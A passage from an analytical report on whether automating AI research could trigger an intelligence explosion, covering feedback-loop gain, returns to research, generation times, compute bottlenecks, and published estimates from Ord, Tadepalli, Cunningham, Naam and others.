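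The condition is simplest when AI does all the research. If a 1% gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, then r × c equals one, and acceleration sustains itself if λ is greater than β. Most of the debate about full automation is about whether λ exceeds β, and published estimates fall on both sides. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the return to research is probably above one, while a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's partly automated loop below the threshold.

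Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this simple version describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use the research to make its models more intelligent, and would presumably choose the better mix of the two.

Epidemics also have a threshold at one, since an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev borrows this idea to define a reproduction number for AI research, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. This is essentially the loop gain. The comparison is useful because improvements, like infections, can spread. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads, in the next round, to 0.7 units at the same laboratory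 and 0.5 units at its rival, through published papers, shared tools and people changing jobs. Neither laboratory passes the threshold by itself. But if both improve by one unit, each improves by 1.2 units in the next round (0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's), so the pair accelerates. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Why a real acceleration may be only a growth spurt

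The calculations so far have all assumed that the elasticities stay constant while efficiency rises a thousandfold, which is unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, and they show how this can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then stops.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving the first but can't improve the second. A tenfold improvement in the first process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A further hundredfold improvement cuts it only to about 50. At the start, a 1% improvement in the first process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, the same 1% improvement raises it by only 0.09%, so the feedback loop has lost most of its strength even though AI is as good at improving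 the first process as before.

Some kinds of improvement have a low ceiling. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use 50% of what the chips can do, perfecting them can at most double efficiency. AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making trained models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network. Rapid progress in the first kind of work may therefore be weak evidence that progress in the second will follow.

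*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the tasks that make up research. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and research needs all of them in fixed proportions. Even if AI does its share instantly and at no cost, output rises at most tenfold, because human researchers can do no more than spend all their time on the remaining tenth. As output approaches that limit, further gains in efficiency add almost nothing. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

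If AI learns to do more kinds of work but gets no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more tasks. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, therefore requires both the range of tasks and the output per chip to grow fast enough, and shows that neither can make up for the other. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

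In this model, acceleration at a given moment requires only that the total elasticity exceed one at that moment, while lasting acceleration requires it to stay above one as efficiency rises without limit. Discussions of "takeoff" often leave out this distinction. Observers can find good evidence of current acceleration and still learn rather little about whether it will last.

Shortages of chips or data could also weaken the loop, as could exhausting a whole approach to AI research. Burtsev considers an approach with a finite limit, near which improvements become harder and harder to find. However strong the feedback was at the start, the reproduction number falls towards zero as research nears the limit. A new architecture might then move the limit and set off another spurt. On this view, an intelligence explosion could in the long run be a series of bursts separated by quieter periods,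 and its average speed would depend on how long it took to find each new approach.

Elasticities can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues think they have been rising, since GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers much more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did. Growth could therefore accelerate later even if the loop gain is below one today, or stall later even if the gain is above one.

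### The slower loop through the economy

The loop requires AI to be good only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* capability, as opposed to the *broad* capabilities that produce most economic value. A system might become very good at speeding up training runs but remain mediocre at running a business or handling unusual complaints from customers. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster and faster inside the laboratories while the rest of the economy grew much as before.

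Broad capabilities matter for a different loop, in which companies earn more money from better AI, spend it on more chips and data, and use these to improve AI further. They can use the chips to train larger models, which raises capability directly, or to run more experiments and more AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress.

The gains from different feedback loops add together. Suppose the software loop has a gain of 0.6. The training compute and data from extra revenue might contribute another 0.3, and the compute for experiments and AI researchers another 0.15. The total is 1.05, just above the threshold of one needed for acceleration, although each part is well below it. Anyone who looked only at software would conclude that the feedback was too weak for growth to accelerate.

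*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in an economy where several kinds of research help one another. Better software helps people design chips, for example, and better chips help people write software. Growth becomes explosive if these technological links and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances quickly enough, though it is far from certain that it will.

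Six years is still slow compared with the software loop, which could in principle run its course in months, because someone has to build chip factories and power supplies for the chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* suggests that the slower loops are more likely to sustain accelerating progress. It puts the chance at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These are judgements, but the ordering makes sense because twice as many chips can do twice as much computing, while twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas.

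A small version of the economic loop already exists within individual companies, whose revenue from AI pays for more computing. But investors supply much of the money, and they respond to expected as well as actual revenue. Spending on computing can therefore exceed what AI earns, and the loop can reverse if investors lose confidence.

This kind of acceleration would not pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips. A government could therefore slow the economic loop by restricting new data centres, but this would do much less to slow a software loop that already had the chips it needed.

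### Why the length of each round matters

The equations above treat the feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement instantly sped up the research. In practice, the loop runs in rounds. A company must develop, train and test a model before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term biologists use for populations and diseases.

Growth that would reach infinity in a finite time under continuous feedback stays finite if the feedback comes in rounds of fixed length. Suppose the speed of improvement equals the square of A, and A starts at one. If the feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the same rule operates in rounds of a year, each adding A² to A, the successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite after any number of years, because only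 finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount.

For a finite-time singularity, therefore, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many rounds, have a finite total.
2. The gains, added up over infinitely many rounds, have no upper limit.

As with the doubling times discussed earlier, the rounds must shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before, but it grows without limit if later rounds take a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first round's time.

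Each round takes half as long as the last in a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years, and Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers took over the work of doubling it. The first doubling takes them two years. It also doubles the speed of the researchers, who run on these computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model reaches infinitely many doublings by then. Ord points out that the real chip industry could not do this because each doubling has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and bringing a new generation of chips into production takes time.

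If one condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. We can put dates on both by assuming that the first round takes a year.

- In one case, the generation times shrink as 1/n (a year, half a year, a third), and each round multiplies A by two to the power of A. Starting from one, A is 2,048 after three rounds, which take less than two years. One round later, it is a number with more than 600 digits. This process has no singularity.
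- In the other, the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. It takes nearly nine years for A to reach ten. This process does have a singularity, about a century after the start.

Only the slow one "explodes" in the mathematical sense, but to anyone living through them, the fast one would seem explosive and the slow one would not. The existence of a singularity is therefore a poor guide to the practical question of whether years of progress will be compressed into months.

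Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In a Jones-type equation with a constant total elasticity, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), for example, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is finite on every date. This could happen if A counted AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew, by having more colleagues' results to build on. Such cases form a narrow band when feedback is continuous, but they become the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth when feedback comes in rounds whose length can't shrink to zero.

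Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Many people would see that as the start of a singularity. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. It would still count as an intelligence explosion, because an efficiency gain of that size would take more than six years at the historical rate of 2.5-fold a year.

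### What stops the rounds from getting shorter

Some rounds can take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions. Better pretraining methods take months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The short rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

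Training and testing set the minimum time needed to produce a new model. Pretraining consists of many small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so they cannot all happen at once. More chips can make each step faster, but only up to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, similarly argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel without making any one of them finish sooner. Trammell compares this to trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers will do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

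Trammell argues more broadly that a laboratory needs ways of dividing research among huge numbers of AI researchers and combining the results. If these methods improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If they lag behind the workforce but improve faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case holds, and the answer may well differ between kinds of research.

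Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that training each generation from scratch would prevent acceleration altogether. In its spreadsheet model, retraining slows the explosion but does not prevent it. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months under all but very extreme assumptions. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. Forethought presents these results as rough, but they suggest that training time could stretch an explosion of three or four months over most of a year, giving people much more time to respond.

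Burtsev derives a similar limit. When a laboratory has so much research capacity that only the wait for the next model holds it back, an initial advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each round. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month rounds, the advantage can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year. Extra researchers can't raise the limit unless they shorten the rounds or strengthen the feedback.

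A minimum generation time rules out a true singularity but still allows very fast progress. Suppose each generation makes algorithms 1.5 times as efficient. With six-month generations, efficiency grows 2.25-fold a year, close to its historical rate. If automation shortens generations to a month and they get no shorter, efficiency grows 130-fold a year, which is more than five years of ordinary progress every year. Ord expects something like steady growth at human speed, then a period in which shortening generations raise the growth rate, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off as some other limit takes effect. Growth is faster than exponential only in the second stage.

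### What each curve would look like in a few years of data

The possibilities are hard to tell apart at first. The table shows algorithmic efficiency along six paths, each starting at 1 with an initial growth rate of 1 per year. The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed.

| Path | Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling out | Total elasticity of 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
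| Exponential | Total elasticity of 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Growth spurt | Total elasticity of 1.3 until efficiency has risen tenfold, then 0.7 | 3.3 | 19 | 72 |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity | Growth rate rises by about 35% a year | 3.2 | 15 | 130 |
| Minimum generation time | Total elasticity of 1.3 until the growth rate reaches 2 a year, then steady growth | 3.3 | 20 | 145 |
| Singularity | Total elasticity of 1.3 throughout | 3.3 | 21 | 2,150 |

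On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line. The fizzling path bends gently below it, and the other four bend upwards. The growth spurt later bends back down, and the path with a minimum generation time straightens out at a steeper slope, but these two differences take time to show. After one year, the four accelerating paths are within a few per cent of each other. Even the gap between 2.4 and 3.3 is small compared with the range of published estimates of efficiency growth, which Cunningham and colleagues report as about threefold to tenfold a year.

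The singular path is far above the rest by the third year only if the elasticity is well above one. With a total elasticity of 1.05, efficiency would rise 26-fold in three years, an average of about 3.0-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.95, it would rise 16-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. The first path reaches infinity in twenty years, while growth on the second keeps slowing forever, but no existing measurement of algorithmic efficiency is precise enough to tell them apart.

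A measured quantity can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If mistakes on some set of tasks become rarer and then stop, that time becomes infinite, while the success rate only reaches 100%. METR's widely used "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long humans take) that a model completes with 50% success, behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but such a system might still be poor at learning new skills.

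The shape of the progress curve is therefore weaker evidence than the parts of the loop that produce it. A total elasticity above one is some evidence for an explosion, but no finite set of measurements can prove that it will stay above one. The generation time is easier to interpret. If a company's rounds take three months each and can't get any shorter, its progress is not heading for a singularity, however steep the curve. The company could still be compressing years of research into months.

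## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that AI research has diminishing returns, but they disagree about how steeply the returns diminish. The return to research, defined as growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, measures this. With a return of 2, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency twice. With a return of 0.5, doubling efficiency once takes two doublings of effort, or four times as much research. A return above one would sustain the acceleration if AI did all the research, but it has to be higher while people still do much of the work.

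### The return to research in the whole economy

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they measured results by total factor productivity, which is the output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Their proxy for effort was spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives a rough number of researchers.

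From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate was 0.32. At 0.27, each doubling of productivity takes nearly 13 times as much research as the last. An AI industry with returns this low would not come close to an intelligence explosion, even if AI did all the research.

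Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and got a similar return, 0.25. They also found that the data barely support any estimate. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, and 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. Their test could not rule out that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity, so any reason to believe that research drives productivity has to come from elsewhere.

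Research effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they did not know how to add up the research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, all of which contributed to it. AI has the same problem, since it is unclear whether the effort behind better language models should include chip designers or the people who write practice problems for training.

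### The return to research in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for five kinds of software. Their richest data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a public network. They used the number of tests per day as a proxy for effort. For the other four kinds of software, they used the number of people who had published papers.

| Field | Period | Estimated return | Range | Simple division of growth rates |
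|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–24 | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–22 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 2015–19 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above one, and the fifth, for the only field with detailed data, is below one. All five are far above the figure for the whole economy. But only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and each of the last four rows relies on a single average rate of progress over the whole period.

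Stockfish also shows how the simple division can mislead when growth isn't steady. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. In an extreme case, a team that never grows and makes slower progress every year would appear to have an infinite return, because the growth rate of its effort is zero, even though its returns are diminishing. Young fields with plenty of easy improvements left are prone to a milder version of this error, and AI may be one of them.

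Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the best-known argument that the return is high enough. It gathers estimates of how long efficiency takes to double: 16 months for training image-recognition systems, four to six months for translation, and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, an Epoch AI study estimated that training efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. The cost of running a model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a compromise of six months, so efficiency quadruples every year. They used the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for effort and concluded that software probably improves faster than effort grows.

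That conclusion depends on the choice of proxy. If the number of researchers doubles every year and they are the only input, the return is 2. If experimental compute makes up half of research effort and grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has been doing, effort grows about 2.6-fold a year and the return falls to roughly 1.5. Using Epoch AI's doubling time of eight months instead of six lowers the return to 1.1, and the ends of Epoch AI's range give 1.8 and 0.6. Leaving out computing therefore makes a runaway look likelier than it is. However, Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency figures miss many of the improvements that made AI useful, such as training a text predictor to hold a conversation, and counting these would raise the return.

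The return for AI software is probably near one, but it could be well above or below that.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that nobody has justified. Such fast and prolonged growth would be extraordinary, so he wants strong evidence for it. He gives reasons to expect slower growth: ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and physical resources run out. He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. For decades computing power grew exponentially, while performance at tasks such as chess improved by roughly the same amount each year.

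Thorstad also examines arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, for example, assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that this is the point in dispute. In this report's terms, Chalmers assumes a loop gain of at least one, and his conclusion follows easily from that.

That reply is hard to fault, but Thorstad's positive case is weaker. An explosion could still happen if ideas get harder to find, because the condition for runaway growth already accounts for that. The growing difficulty slowed progress in the past partly because the number of researchers rose by only a few per cent a year. The number of AI researchers could grow as fast as their work improves efficiency, and then the outcome depends on whether the return to research effort is above or below 1. Evidence that the return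 is positive and finite doesn't show which.

The chess example has the same problem of scale, because a chess rating is roughly logarithmic. Erdil and colleagues convert ratings into computing power with a formula in which every doubling of speed adds about 99 points, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in efficiency. The main difference between chess and AI research is that a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs.

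Thorstad's opponents sometimes cite economic models instead. In a LessWrong discussion of *the ai explosion might never happen*, one participant argued that the best quantitative models, especially Davidson's, suggest that the explosion will happen. Another read much of Davidson's report and found the two views mostly compatible, but remained more conservative about self-improvement. These models can't settle Thorstad's objection by themselves, because whether they predict an explosion depends on the returns to research that the modeler assumes. His demand for evidence is fair, and the estimates above only partly meet it.

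### The apple-picking model

So far, "research effort" has been a single quantity to which people and AI systems both contribute. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches.

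Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach. H and A are the search efforts of humans and agents, each scaled by how quickly they find apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

q × e^−(H + A) + (1 − q) × e^−H

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach only the lower half of the apples on a tree. If agents work alone until they can reach no more, half the apples remain, all of them high, and another round of agents would pick nothing. If people work alone until half the apples are gone, the remaining half are spread evenly over the tree, and agents could still pick a quarter of the original crop. Jones's equation uses a single number for "the level of technology", which cannot represent this difference.

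A laboratory that spends its money well will therefore use agents first and then go back to people. If agents find low apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and half the apples are low, the laboratory should use agents until they have picked eight-ninths of the apples they can reach. After that, people find more apples per dollar. The agents produce a one-time jump, after which human progress continues at the same proportional rate as before, whereas most other models of AI research predict a lasting rise in the rate. The jumps could blend into a smooth curve over time, because companies update their models often and people's discoveries can open up new work for agents, a possibility that the basic model leaves out.

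Cunningham and Shetty draw much of their evidence from a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One human idea, a new training rule called Muon, saved 21% in a single step, and developers elsewhere have since used it to train large language models. AI systems helped with four of the recent records. Two of these, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, replaced slow loops with faster library calls and merged two operations on the chip.

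In a similar exercise, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them worked, for a total gain of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself, but did not consider them groundbreaking research.

Spending more on agents runs into the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment on the GPT-2 contest in which human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that one run of an agent in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work. A second run would not add the same amount again, because the agent had already found the improvements it was able to find.

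Better models can reach higher, so this evidence about the agents of early 2026 doesn't limit their successors. The apple-picking model also allows for an intelligence explosion. With human work held fixed, each apple picked could make the next generation of agents taller. If picking 100 apples puts 80 more within reach, the harvests shrink from 100 to 80 to 64 and so on, and the total approaches 500. If it puts 120 more within reach, each harvest is larger than the last until the agents come to a part of the tree with fewer apples. Whether AI research can sustain itself then depends on how many moderately difficult improvements lie just above the agents' current reach. No one has counted them, and the number probably varies between areas of research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that most improvements to pretraining are hard to reach, because testing a change takes a long and expensive run,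 while better prompts and tools for existing models are easier to reach.

### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have put numbers into the three factors of the loop gain, measuring capability on the ECI.

Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips each grew at close to that rate, so research effort also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore grew about as fast as effort, which implies a return to research of about 1.

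Among past models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) was associated with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points. If algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, tripling it would add about seven points.

**Response of research effort: unknown.** They therefore worked out how large it would have to be. The condition is

1 × response × 6.5 > 1

so the response must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. Each additional ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

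To see whether this is realistic, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The gap is 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, the response was

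ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% a point. Multiplying the three factors gives a loop gain of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, which is 0.56. To reach one, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

The result moves a lot when the inputs do.

| Change to the calibration | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models | 0.21 |
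| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| True uplift is twofold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies only to human labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much as more compute does | 0.28 |
| Uplift is 1.3-fold over the first eight points and 3.1-fold over the last eight | 0.91 |

Only one of these changes takes the loop past the threshold. Correcting most of the likely errors would lower the figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very probably an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Making engineers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research, because experiments need chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and the 0.19 in the table is based on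 that share.

The last row matters most for what happens next. The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, but whether progress accelerates now depends on the effect of the next point. If AI was of little use to researchers in early 2025 and became very useful in 2026, the current response is well above the average. The even split into two blocks of eight points is only an illustration, but it shows that a loop with an average gain of 0.56 could already have a current gain close to one.

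Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. In tests of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. All three figures rose, but none converts directly into research effort. The apple-picking model is also a reason for caution, because a new AI model's contribution may be largest just after its release and shrink as it uses up the improvements within its reach. Salvaggio reports a later METR estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress substantially.

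The surge in spending on AI agents also makes research effort grow faster, and if efficiency growth doesn't speed up to match, the measured return to research falls. A laboratory could then have increasingly useful AI while its loop gain stays the same.

### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. On the September calibration, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

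Naam's chart of the loop's strength credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap between the two estimates must come mainly from the inputs. The most likely source is the response of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways of estimating. One is to ask how much faster researchers work, which leads to 0.56. The other is to multiply the share of the research budget that goes on running AI by the value of a more capable AI worker. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as having 15–30% more AI workers. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running them, the calculation is

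0.10 × 0.15 × 6.5 = 0.10
0.10 × 0.30 × 6.5 = 0.20

These inputs reproduce Naam's range, but so would other combinations. Limiting the fourfold uplift to labour, which makes up a third of research effort, gives 0.19, and limiting a twofold uplift the same way gives 0.09. Using the whole economy's return to research, 0.25 to 0.32, gives 0.14 to 0.18. This last calculation is the least convincing, because estimated returns in software are several times higher.

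The disagreement is then largely about whether to trust what engineers report or what companies spend. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Spending understates that help at a time of rapid change, because a company may take months to shift its budget towards a tool that has suddenly become useful. No leading company publishes the share of its research budget that goes on running AI, so the 10% is a guess. If that share grows quickly, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests it can, an estimate based on spending soon goes out of date. At the higher value for a better AI worker, the loop gain reaches one when AI takes about half of the budget, but at the lower value it stays just below one even if AI takes all of it.

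Naam also thinks that diminishing returns would persist even if AI did all the research. This is true, but a return above one would be enough to overcome them. The software estimates, though, are based on research by humans, whose training and hunches differ. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more often. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam argues that more agents help solve many problems quickly but do much less to solve harder ones. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute. If they are right, the return to AI research effort will be lower than the historical figures suggest, and a feedback loop that looks just strong enough by those figures would be too weak to produce an intelligence explosion.

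The gap between a loop gain of 0.15 and one of 0.56 matters even if neither leads to an explosion. When the gain is below one, the loop makes steady progress 1/(1 − gain) times as fast as growth in people and chips would alone. A gain of 0.56 therefore makes progress about 2.3 times as fast, while a gain of 0.15, the middle of Naam's range, speeds it up by less than a fifth.

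## Whether scarce computing hardware would stop the loop

The estimates of the loop gain come from a period when AI companies bought far more chips each year. In an acceleration driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay the same while the number of AI researchers multiplied, and nobody has yet seen research under those conditions. A shortage of chips could slow research because experiments need them, or because some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. How long the shortage lasted would depend on how quickly people could build more hardware.

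### Unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a better training method works, and AI systems doing research would have to do the same. GovAI bases its estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's inference compute, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. So once models match expert researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. They would have to share the experimental compute that a few thousand people use now.

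Several models of the loop leave out the compute that experiments need. Ord calculates the amount of AI labour by multiplying compute by efficiency, and treats compute as constant because efficiency would grow much faster. Tadepalli also models chips only as a way of running AI researchers, so the finding that acceleration lasted in 49% of simulations doesn't account for experiments.

Economists usually describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

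R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), w is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. R, K and L all start at one.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with equal weights the formula simplifies to

R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With compute fixed at one, ten times as much labour gives 2/1.1, or about 1.8, times the research effort. As labour grows without limit, 1/L falls towards zero and research effort approaches its maximum of 2. Similarly, if a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, instant thinking can only halve the total time. If σ is about 0.83, then ρ is about −0.2 and the maximum is about 2⁵, or 32.

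| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | None |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour but enormously at 10,000 times, so a company will not learn which row applies from its experience with its first useful AI researchers. The results also depend on the weight given to compute. The ceiling of 32 is for a weight of one-half, and it drops to 7.6 if the weight is two-thirds and rises to 243 if it is one-third.

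Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for runaway growth. When σ is above one, the earlier condition applies (λ greater than β). When σ is exactly one, research effort has no ceiling, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. If that weight is a half, the return to research has to exceed 2 rather than 1. When σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate for ever only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

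Research with a ceiling could still speed up enough to count as an intelligence explosion. Suppose that unlimited AI researchers arrive on one day, that chips stay fixed, that λ and β are both one, and that efficiency had been growing 2.5-fold a year. With a ceiling of 32, three ordinary years of progress would take six months, though the burst would fade as the problems got harder. The same progress would take just under three years with a ceiling of 5.7 and eight years with a ceiling of 2. Progress in the last case is slower than the ordinary pace because ordinary progress relied on adding people and chips every year.

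The burst is slower if extra effort partly duplicates existing work. With λ and β both at 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes research only eight times as fast, and the same three years of progress take almost a year.

### What four companies' spending suggests

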